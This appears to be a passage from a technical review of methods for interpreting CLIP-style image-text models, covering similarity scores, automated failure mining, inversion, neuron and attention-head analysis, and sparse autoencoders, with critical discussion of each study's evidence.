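Suppose the text embeddings of "kitchen" and "office" are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first coordinate represents something that texts about rooms share and photographs lack. The two texts have a similarity of 0.64, but a kitchen photograph at (0, 1, 0) scores 0.6 with "kitchen" and 0 with "office". So the scores for this photograph clearly separate the two words, even though their text embeddings are similar.

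Two words can also be dissimilar to each other yet both match the same photograph. If "stove" and "sink" point at right angles to each other, their similarity is 0, but a photograph that contains both can lie halfway between them and score 0.71 with each. Schrodi and colleagues compared classes as pictures and as words, and found that the two orderings seldom agreed better than random ones, which suggests that such disagreements are common.

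*Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) studied links between texts by comparing CLIP's text encoder with human ratings. In the encoder's last layer, two sentences had an average similarity of 0.25, so a score of 0.25 between two texts may not indicate any association. In GPT-2, a language model with a similar design trained only to predict the next word, the average never fell below 0.97. These averages differ between models and layers, which is another reason to measure the baseline in step 3 instead of choosing a fixed threshold.

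CLIP's similarity scores agreed with human ratings more closely for nouns than for verbs. When the scores were computed from the encoder's output for the whole text, their rank correlation with the ratings was 0.73 on 65 noun pairs and 0.13 on 3,500 verb pairs. The verbs that CLIP places close to "cook" may therefore have little to do with cooking, though they still show how CLIP arranges texts in its embedding space.

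Even a reliable similarity score is a single number, so you can't tell from it what two concepts have in common. "Kitchen" and "bathroom" could be close because both have tiles, have running water or are rooms. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, make this objection to cosine similarity. They trained a linear probe for each of 278 attributes, such as "is dangerous" and "tastes good", using the embeddings of 1,854 kinds of object. A probe can show that an attribute is readable from the embeddings, but as the experiments on binding showed, the match score may not use it.

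### Texts that the encoder barely distinguishes

A list of close neighbours can also show which differences in meaning the text encoder barely represents. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that finds these differences automatically in three steps.

First, MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. Among the pairs that another text model, DistilRoBERTa, gives a similarity below 0.7, it keeps the 150 with the most similar CLIP embeddings. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". Next, a language model reads the pairs and describes the patterns it finds, for example that CLIP ignores quantity words. Finally, a language model writes new pairs that fit each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP gives these similar embeddings too.

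GPT-4 listed 14 patterns, including negation, number, position and who does what to whom. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a similarity above 0.88. Without the 150 pairs, the language models listed only 2 of the 14 patterns, and an average of 29% of the new pairs passed, so most of the information came from the 150 pairs rather than from papers about these faults in GPT-4's training data.

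Tong and colleagues also had image generators draw 100 of the new pairs. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which pairs came from MultiMon, judged that 80% of the pairs led to at least one wrong picture. When MultiMon started from random pairs of captions instead of similar ones, the figure was about 20%. But the generators also make errors of their own, so a wrong picture is weak evidence about CLIP in particular. On 27 texts from the paper's figures, DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, failed about 71% of the time, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder isn't public, failed 69% of the time.

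MultiMon compares texts only with other texts, so users need to check its results on photographs. The limit given earlier for CLIP-blind pairs of images also applies to pairs of texts. If two texts have a similarity of 0.88, their match scores with the same photograph could differ by up to 0.49, although the difference will usually be much smaller. To find out whether CLIP confuses a few cups in a kitchen with many, a user should score both descriptions against photographs of each scene.

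In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) tried a similar method on images. They had GPT-3.5 look for patterns in the cases where CLIP and DINOv2 found different neighbours, but their evidence is mostly individual examples.

### Descriptions that a model prefers

A ranking can find only the associations on its list. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, had a language model write the candidates instead. They asked Mistral-7B 25 questions about every concept in a dataset, such as each species of flower, and measured how well its answers matched photographs of that concept. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Mistral to write answers that scored higher. For a description $d$ and photographs $x_1$ to $x_n$, the reward was

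$$\text{reward}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa\, s(x_i,d) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $\kappa$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the two terms. KL measures how far the adjusted model's output has moved from the original Mistral's, and penalizing that distance keeps the descriptions readable. After training, ChatGPT sorted the descriptions by whether they gave any information about the concept and whether that information was visual. For example, "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by a name gives no information, while a sentence that calls the bobolink a North American bird is informative but not visual.

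For flowers, 45% of the descriptions that CLIP preferred gave no information, and 64% of the rest were non-visual. Together, these account for about 80% of all the descriptions. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

| Photographs | No information | Only non-visual information | Some visual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Pet breeds | 38% | 28% | 34% |
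| Bird species | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| Dog breeds | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Aircraft models | 42% | 52% | 6% |

The results differed greatly between models. With SigLIP, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative in five of the six datasets. The texts it scored highly for the Chihuahua ended up being stories about the writer's late dog Huey. These resemble the captions people write for their own photographs, so the search may have found a familiar style of caption rather than an association with Chihuahuas.

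Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions helped CLIP label photographs. On flowers, averaging OpenAI's 80 templates gave 63.3% accuracy. Visual descriptions raised this to 66.9%, non-visual ones to 73.5%, and ones with no information to 72.2%. On birds, only visual descriptions helped, raising accuracy from 51.5% to 53.4%, while descriptions with no information lowered it to 46.5%. The full set of descriptions beat the templates in 33 of the 42 pairings of seven models with six datasets, and the analysis covers only those 33.

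There are several reasons for caution. ChatGPT's sorting agreed with human judgement 86% of the time on whether a description was informative and 88% on whether it was visual. Reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next. Most importantly, the reward depends only on how well a description matches photographs of the right concept, so a phrase that raises the match with every photograph gets as high a reward as one that fits only a particular flower. Subtracting the average score with other photographs, as in step 3 of the kitchen procedure, would avoid this.

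A non-visual description can also correlate with visible features. Plants from one region may share a type of leaf, and photographs taken there may share a landscape. Oneata and colleagues found that encoders trained only on images predicted even non-visual attributes about as well as language models did. "Native to Europe" could therefore match something visible in the picture, although the method doesn't show what.

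### The random-word control

If a description improves accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that CLIP used its content. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing descriptions with nonsense. An earlier method had GPT-3 write several descriptions of each class, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged an image's match scores with all of them. Roth and colleagues kept the format but substituted random words like "foot loud" or random strings of characters. These are the results for a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32):

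| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.0% |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 59.0% |

Random text did as well as the real descriptions, so most of their benefit probably comes from averaging over several versions of the text. Each phrasing shifts the embedding in its own way, and averaging reduces the effect of those shifts. But adding random noise directly to the finished text embeddings didn't help, so the random text has to go through the text encoder.

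In another test, Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average over its descriptions. Accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% achieved with plain class names. A high match score with "a round shape" is therefore poor evidence that a round shape made CLIP recognise the waffle.

Still, the content of the descriptions affects CLIP's results, even though correct content adds little on average. Giving each class another class's descriptions lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and by almost 10 on satellite images. It made almost no difference on pet breeds, probably because one breed's descriptions also fit many others. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual labels than random text did, even where random text gave higher accuracy. Adding the broad category worked better than adding detailed descriptions,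 probably because it clarifies ambiguous names, as OpenAI's "a type of pet" did.

Averaging probably doesn't explain all of Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' results. Their 80 templates were already averaged, and on flowers the preferred descriptions still scored 10 points higher. In Roth and colleagues' test on the same flower dataset, random text scored only about 3 points higher than averaged templates. But Mistral had learned from photographs of each flower, an advantage that the random text lacked.

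The content of the descriptions, or at least their style, also seems to matter somewhat. CLIP reached 73.7% on flowers with its own preferred descriptions and 69.8% with those preferred by ALIGN, an early Google model trained in a similar way. Testing nonsense of the same length for each flower would be a useful further control, because so many of the successful descriptions contained no information.

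The same control works for "kitchen". If "a kitchen with a stove" scores higher than "a kitchen" on kitchen photographs, one can also test "a kitchen with a foot loud" and "a kitchen with a bathtub". If the nonsense phrase raises the score as much as "with a stove" does, the added length may be the cause. If "with a stove" raises the score and "with a bathtub" lowers it, the content affects the score.

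### Making a picture that matches a text

Inversion searches for an image instead of a text. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the match score with a chosen text. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, applied it to CLIP. In simplified form, they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

$$s(A(x),t) - \alpha\,\text{TV}(x) - \beta\lVert x\rVert_1$$

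At each step, $A$ randomly shifts, rotates, recolours or blurs the image with noise, which discourages fragile pixel patterns and favours shapes that survive such changes. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it favours smooth areas. The last term limits the pixel values. Over 3,400 steps, the image grows from 64 to 224 pixels on each side.

The images could combine concepts that rarely appear together. For example, the text "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a recognisable picture of that scene. But "a big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, a clear example of bag-of-words behaviour.

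Some harmless texts produced sexualised images. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names and ran an automatic checker for sexual content. It flagged 94 of the images for one actress. With OpenAI's model, it flagged an average of 66 images for each of the five women and 14 for each of the four men. The averages were 17 and 10.5 with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and 37 and 11 with a model trained on LAION-400M. The training data therefore seem to matter a great deal, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's contained many explicit images. The checker's count is less reliable than a human one would be, because inverted images look unlike the photographs that such programs usually process.

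The words closest to a phrase can differ from those closest to the image inverted from it. For "A beautiful landscape", the checker flagged images in all three attempts. Kazemi and colleagues compared the text with a list of nearly 12,000 words, and the 20 closest were harmless, such as "scenic", "nature" and "mountains". The words closest to the inverted image were mostly obscenities and insults, so checking only the words closest to the text would have missed the problem.

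The list of words near the image also needs caution. It includes "zip", "upper" and slurs with no sexual meaning, none of which has an obvious connection with the picture. Some rare words may be close to many unnatural images, whatever text the images were made from. Inverting neutral texts and subtracting each word's average similarity with the resulting images from its score would show how much of the list is due to this effect.

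Inversion can also make a slight preference look absolute. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted "a successful student in university", another CLIP model labelled 98% of the images as men. Since the search keeps raising the score, even a small advantage for male faces could decide almost every image. The 98% figure doesn't measure how much lower a photograph of a successful female student would score. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that associations found by inversion may not appear in ordinary uses of CLIP. If inverting "kitchen" produced an image full of copper pans, that would be a good reason to test copper pans on real photographs, but not evidence that they cause errors.

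### Which properties of words go with errors

Instead of studying one word at a time, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, looked for properties that many difficult words have in common. They used SVO-Probes, a dataset with over 48,000 pairs of images and sentences. Each sentence comes with a picture that fits it and another that differs in the subject, the verb or the object. For "The girl is standing in the grass", the wrong picture might show a dog standing in the grass. For each case, they computed

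$$D = s(x_{\text{right}},t) - s(x_{\text{wrong}},t)$$

CLIP chooses the right picture if $D$ is positive. It chose correctly in 89% of cases when the object differed, 87% when the subject differed and 81% when the verb differed.

Castro and colleagues then related the scores to hundreds of properties of the words. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word names furniture, they compared the average scores with and without the property. For numerical properties, such as word frequency and concreteness, they calculated correlations. People had rated the words' concreteness from 1 to 5, and Castro and colleagues give "table" (4.9) and "beauty" (2.93) as examples.

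When the words common to both pictures were more concrete, both match scores rose, but the wrong picture's score rose faster, so $D$ shrank. Castro and colleagues conclude that concrete words confuse CLIP. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) used gradients, which measure how small changes affect the score, and found that concrete words contribute more to a match than abstract ones, even after accounting for word frequency. The two results are compatible because if "table" contributes strongly to the score, it will do so for any picture with a table, and the difference between a girl and a dog next to it will matter less.

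More frequent words raised both scores but barely changed $D$. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP recognises rare concepts much less accurately. The results don't conflict, because here the frequent or rare word fits both pictures and can't help CLIP choose between them.

The method has a further limitation because it examines one property at a time. Concrete words may also be more common or appear in longer sentences, so a correlation with concreteness could come from something else. A regression that included all the properties together would help to separate them:

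$$D_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{concreteness}_i + b_2\,\text{frequency}_i + b_3\,\text{length}_i + \dots + e_i$$

Each coefficient $b$ would estimate the effect of one property with the others held constant, and $e_i$ would be whatever the properties leave unexplained. Testing hundreds of properties separately also produces some false findings, because at the 5% threshold that Castro and colleagues used, one in twenty properties with no effect would pass by chance.

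CLIP did worse when both pictures fitted a household word. $D$ was 0.032 lower on average for "sofa", and 0.015 lower for a group of words about the home, such as "bed", "window" and "room". Castro and colleagues list furniture among the topics on which CLIP performs worse. But most of the topics on which it performs better, such as weather and landscapes, come from cases where the word fits only one of the pictures. CLIP may therefore recognise a sofa well but have trouble telling who is sitting on it, perhaps because the sofa fills so much of both pictures. Testing how well it recognises sofas would require pairs of pictures in which the same person sits on a sofa in one and on something else in the other.

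## Finding associations inside the model

Match scores can show that an apron raises a photograph's score for "kitchen", but not which part of the network is responsible. To find out, researchers read the numbers inside the image encoder or split the finished embedding into pieces. When a piece seems to carry an association, they can test it by ablation, which removes the piece or fixes it at its average value, or by steering, which sets it to a chosen value, usually a high one. If the piece does carry the association, the match scores or labels should change as expected.

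### Neurons that respond to a subject

The smallest piece is a neuron, one of the numbers that a layer computes from a picture. Goh and colleagues examined neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder, mostly in a mid-sized ResNet, using two methods. In the simpler one, they ran a large collection of images through the encoder and looked at those that gave a neuron its highest values. In the other, feature visualisation, they changed the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's value, much as the inversion in the previous section raises the match score.

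The best-known neuron responds to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and pictures of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "banana" and "lemon". Of 50 neurons that Goh and colleagues checked, 76% had a clear subject, 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. Many neurons also respond more weakly to things associated with their subject. For example, a neuron for morning responds to pictures of breakfast.

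The images that activate a neuron most strongly can hide its weaker responses. Goh and colleagues studied a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", labelling over 400 images by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. The moderate responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the neuron was about flags and place names.

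OpenAI reports that a "Middle East" neuron is associated with terrorism and that an "immigration" neuron responds to Latin America. An association in one neuron could be a coincidence, so Goh and colleagues also compared whole layers. They gave the image encoder pictures of written words, recorded the activations of all the neurons for each word, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Apart from words containing "terror", the word closest to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. Hamidieh and colleagues later found a related association in an OpenCLIP model by ranking photographs of faces, so the link isn't confined to one neuron or one method.

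The lack of a neuron for a concept, however, is weak evidence that CLIP doesn't represent it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. They looked for a "San Francisco" neuron but didn't find one, and they couldn't break the city down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They believe the information is spread across many neurons, perhaps as a direction in the space of all their values. Neurons also differ between models. Every CLIP model Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

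### From a word to its neurons

It is also possible to start from a word and look for the neurons that affect its score. If $x_k$ is the value of neuron $k$ for a picture, $v$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a matrix that connects the two, then the match score is roughly proportional to

$$x^{\top}Wv = \sum_k x_k\,(Wv)_k$$

The number $(Wv)_k$ is the weight of neuron $k$ for that text. The formula is only an approximation because it leaves out how the encoder combines different parts of the picture.

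Goh and colleagues applied the method to sentences such as "I am feeling bored" and kept the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion. "Bored" combined a neuron for relaxation with one for grumpiness, and "surprised" combined celebration with shock. Some combinations were more troubling, such as the one for "pressured", which included a neuron for Asian culture.

They then tested the combinations by steering. While the encoder processed a blank image, they raised the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion and checked that the score for the emotion's name went up. This is evidence for the most important neuron in each combination, but not for the others. They had also removed some neurons from the lists by hand. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for "kitchen", but it would require only the text embedding and the matrix.

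### Splitting the embedding by head and patch

If many neurons share a concept such as San Francisco, it may be easier to study larger components. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, chose attention heads, the components that Dyslexify switches off. Each layer of a Vision Transformer adds its output to a running vector, so the vector at the end is the sum of everything the layers have added. With $c_{i,l,h}$ for what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $i$, the embedding before scaling to length 1 is

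$$W_I f(x) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + r$$

The remainder $r$ contains the starting vector and the output of the MLPs, small networks that process each patch's vector separately between the attention steps. Every term lies in the space that images and texts share, so the dot product of a term and a text embedding gives that term's contribution to the match score.

Most of the terms matter little. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, the accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to the attention layers had little effect until they reached the last four, which left 64 heads to explain.

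They described each head with a procedure called TextSpan:

1. Record what the head adds to the embedding for many different images.
2. Embed a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, which ChatGPT wrote.
3. Multiply each description's embedding by the head's output for every image, and choose the description whose results vary most between images. A description that gets the same result for every image can't explain what the head distinguishes.
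4. Remove the chosen direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice adds something new.
5. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, up to 60 per head.

Some heads clearly specialise:

| Head | Role | Some of its first descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
| Layer 22, head 3 | Objects | "A table", "A jacket" |
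| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with four people", "An image of the number 10" |

To check how much the descriptions cover, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lies along its 60 descriptions and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was still 72.8%. ChatGPT's descriptions did better than common English words or random directions at every set size the researchers tried, so the descriptions' meaning mattered.

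This method could help with the kitchen photograph from the first section, which scored 0.24 with "office" and 0.23 with "kitchen". Subtracting one text embedding from the other and multiplying the result by each term shows where the lead of 0.01 comes from. The answer might look like this (the numbers are invented, and a positive number favours "office"):

| Part of the picture | Object heads | Location heads | Sum |
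|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and desk lamp | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.035 |
| Stove and sink | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.022 |
| Everything else | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Sum | +0.008 | +0.002 | +0.010 |

The laptop and lamp cause the error. Without their contribution, "kitchen" would win by 0.025. CCI, the measure of background errors, has the weakness that it uses only the winning label's score. This calculation avoids that weakness because it uses the difference between two labels' scores.

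The patches seem to be meaningful. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, a head that specialises in geography responded most to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contribution came from the patches that show the tower. Adding up the contributions from all the heads also gave a map of where an object is. On a test with hand-drawn outlines, the map put 75.2% of the pixels on the correct side of the outline, against 70.3% for the best older method.

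But the sum includes only direct contributions. An early layer may add little to the final vector but change what later heads pick up, and the formula counts that effect as part of the later heads' contributions. As with CCI, a patch's vector in a late layer also reflects the rest of the picture. Some heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may do nothing coherent, work only in combination, or track a property that isn't in the pool of descriptions.

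### Switching off the location heads

If certain heads represent the setting, switching them off should make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird, and vice versa. The researchers read the descriptions of all the heads, marked those concerned with geography or with location in general, and replaced their output with its average. They then looked at accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result:

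| OpenCLIP model | Location heads off | Random heads off, best of five | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |

This is good evidence that much of ViT-L/14's association between background and bird depends on the location heads. Removing them raised accuracy by 25 points. Some of that gain may not be specific to these heads, since removing random heads raised accuracy by 10 points, but that figure is the best of five attempts and so favours the random control. The largest model gained only 6 points and stayed below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Either its association between background and bird depends on other components, or its heads are harder to classify from their descriptions.

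The remedy also depends on the task. The descriptions of the location heads include "Cozy home interior", so these heads probably help CLIP tell a kitchen from an office. Someone who sorts photographs of rooms would want to keep these heads. Dyslexify involved a similar choice, since switching off the heads that respond to writing made CLIP worse at reading.

### Describing a picture in a few words

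The description of a head applies to all pictures. To describe a single picture, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild its embedding from the embeddings of a few words. Their vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions, such as "coffee" and "birthday party", after they had removed explicit content and near-duplicates. To correct for the modality gap, the method first subtracts the average image from the picture's embedding and the average word from each word's. If $z$ is the adjusted image embedding, the columns of $C$ are the adjusted words and $w$ lists their weights, SpLiCE solves

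$$\min_{w\ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt embedding is from the real one. The second is the sum of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them exactly zero. $\lambda$ controls the length of the list, which is usually 5 to 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. CLIP doesn't place opposites in opposite directions, and even adding "not" in front of a word gave an average similarity of 0.87 to the original word.

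A small example shows how such a list differs from a ranking. Suppose the vocabulary has three words. "Kitchen" is (1, 0, 0), "laptop" is (0, 1, 0) and "office" is (0, 0.90, 0.44), so "office" is close to "laptop". The photograph of the kitchen with a laptop is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The solution is:

| Word | Similarity to the photograph | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "laptop" | 0.80 | 0.70 |
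| "office" | 0.72 | 0 |
| "kitchen" | 0.60 | 0.50 |

"Office" gets no weight because "laptop" already accounts for the part of the picture that "office" matches. The list "laptop, kitchen" describes the scene correctly, but a classifier with the labels "office" and "kitchen" would still choose "office". Each word's contribution to the score for "office" is its weight multiplied by its similarity to "office", so "laptop" contributes 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and "kitchen" contributes nothing. If we set the weight of "laptop" to zero, the classifier would choose "kitchen". The association is therefore in the overlap between "laptop" and "office", which a user who read only the list of words would miss.

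The results on real pictures need the same care. Bhalla and colleagues got lists of 7 to 20 words for everyday photographs from COCO. One list included the text on a sign, another "macro shot", and a third a phrase for black-and-white photography. "Lilac flowers" appeared often for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of those pictures show purple flowers, so CLIP was recognising something in the pictures. "Doll" was the seventh most common word for kimonos, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that this association comes from CLIP or from how captions describe people in kimonos.

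To test whether words affect the predictions their meanings suggest, the researchers removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the descriptions of celebrity photographs. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. With a linear probe, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. On Waterbirds, removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised a linear probe's accuracy on water birds on land from 48% to 60% and lowered its accuracy on land birds on land by one point. These tests show that the words matter in the embeddings SpLiCE rebuilds, but it is less certain that they matter as much in the original embeddings.

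The rebuilt embeddings lose a lot of information. With lists of 20 to 35 words, their accuracy on scene photographs was 66%, compared with 67% for CLIP, but on the everyday photographs of VOC2007 it was 83%, compared with 92%. By cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to details without meaning, such as lighting and camera angle. But some of the lost information may be meaningful and still impossible to express as a list of words. For example, "red, blue, mug, plate" doesn't record which object is red, although linear probes can often read that from a CLIP embedding.

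SpLiCE also can't identify concepts that are missing from its vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are animals with long names, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. A user can add the names of household objects in the same way, but has to think of the missing words first. The lists also consist mostly of nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way of writing "yellow" and "fruit", which is similar to the explanation for the purple lemon.

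### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder avoids the fixed vocabulary by learning its own directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) draws the same contrast between SpLiCE, whose dictionary is fixed, and a method called DN-CBM, which learns its own. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding $u$ as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a large set:

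$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(u-b)\big), \qquad \hat u = b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert u-\hat u\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation $a_k$ is the amount of direction $k$ in the picture, and $b$ is a learned offset. The loss has the same two parts as SpLiCE's, one for accuracy and one for brevity, but training also adjusts the directions. Newer versions often drop the brevity part and keep only the $K$ largest activations. The directions have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents from the images that activate it.

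Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured whether each direction stands for one thing. For each direction, they averaged how similar the images that activate it are to one another according to DINOv2, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. A score near 1 means the images look alike. When people compared two sets of images and picked the more focused one, they chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time, and over 93% of the time when the scores were far apart.

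The best original neuron in each tested layer of a CLIP ViT-L scored 0.01. The best direction in an autoencoder with no more directions than the layer had neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In the final layer, about 90% of the autoencoder's directions scored higher than the original neurons.

This seems to contradict Goh and colleagues, who found a clear subject for three quarters of their neurons, but they studied a different kind of network and judged the neurons by eye. The score would also underrate a neuron like the one for Spider-Man. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" share a subject but look nothing alike, so DINOv2 would probably give them a low similarity.

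Short descriptions lose information here as well. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, one active direction per image accounted for 31% of the variation in the embeddings, 20 for 67% and 50 for 75%. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve this trade-off by training one autoencoder to give descriptions of several lengths at once. If $\hat u_i$ is the embedding rebuilt from only the $k_i$ largest activations, and $k_i$ doubles from one length to the next, the loss is

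$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\lVert u-\hat u_i\rVert_2^2$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each length counts. The short descriptions have to capture the most important content, and the longer ones add detail. This design is called a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. Pach and colleagues used a related version.

With more weight on short descriptions, 83% of the autoencoder's activations were zero, and the rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the originals. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings gave the rebuilt ones the same ImageNet label 98.7% of the time. But this autoencoder had 6,144 directions, so a typical picture still used about a thousand of them, too many for anyone to read as a description.

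Zaigrajew and colleagues named the directions by matching each one to the vocabulary word with the closest CLIP embedding, then checked the matches and verified over 120 concepts. Even their smallest autoencoders have 4,096 directions, so most directions still have no reliable name. This method also brings back the problem of the fixed vocabulary, since a direction for something the vocabulary lacks will get the name of something else.

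### Separate directions for images and texts

The closest word can mislead for another reason, which is that a direction found in images may play no part in texts. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on embeddings of both kinds from COCO, using CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by generating its output piece by piece. For each direction they computed

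$$\text{modality score}_k = \frac{\bar a_k^{\text{images}}}{\bar a_k^{\text{images}} + \bar a_k^{\text{texts}}}$$

where $\bar a_k$ is the direction's average activation. The score is 1 for a direction that only images use, 0 for one that only texts use, and 0.5 for one that both use equally. In all four models, almost every direction served images or texts nearly exclusively, and very few served both.

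CLIP can still match the two because the directions overlap. Many of them are almost at right angles to the part of the space that separates images from texts, so an image direction and a text direction can point nearly the same way. Papadimitriou and colleagues find such pairs with a "bridge score":

$$B_{jk} = \overline{a_j^{\text{image}}\,a_k^{\text{text}}}\;\times\;(d_j\cdot d_k)$$

The first factor is high if direction $j$ is active in pictures whose captions activate direction $k$. The second is high if the two directions are similar. Someone studying "kitchen" could therefore find the text directions that the word activates and list the image directions with the highest bridge scores to them. The list might include directions for stoves, tiles and aprons. It would depend on COCO's captions as well as on the model, because the first factor reflects which pictures and captions occur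 together.

### Whether another run finds the same directions

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, with 4,096 directions each. They matched the directions of every two runs as closely as possible, and the average similarity between matched directions was only 0.16. But the 512 most active directions accounted for about 99% of all activation, and when the researchers compared only those from each run, the average rose to 0.92. These directions also stayed much the same when they changed the ratio of images to texts in the training data.

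The objection that learned directions are arbitrary therefore applies mainly to rarely used directions, which may well include those for unusual associations. A direction for stoves will probably appear in every training run, but one for newspaper used as toilet paper may not. It would be sensible to train several autoencoders and trust a rare association only if it recurs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) deals with transferring an ablation from one training run to another.

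### Steering with learned directions

Even a direction that recurs may have the wrong name. One way to check is to change its activation and look at the effect. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, did this with an image generator, Kandinsky 2.2, which draws a picture from a CLIP embedding. He trained an autoencoder on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, set one direction at a time to a new value $\alpha$, and then added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. With that correction, the edit is simply

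$$u' = \hat u + (\alpha - a_k)\,d_k + (u - \hat u) = u + (\alpha - a_k)\,d_k$$

The autoencoder's errors cancel, so everything else in the embedding stays as it was.

Of the 163,840 directions, only about 58,000 were ever active. Some of these represented golden retrievers, times of day, two of something, or image borders. To see what a direction does, Daujotas added it to the embedding of a standard picture at 7.5 times its highest natural activation and had the generator draw the result. A person judged that the pictures clearly showed the intended change for 88% of 200 randomly chosen directions. Such a large push shows how the generator interprets a direction, but gives little evidence of how the direction affects real photographs at ordinary strength. The generator may also add associations of its own.

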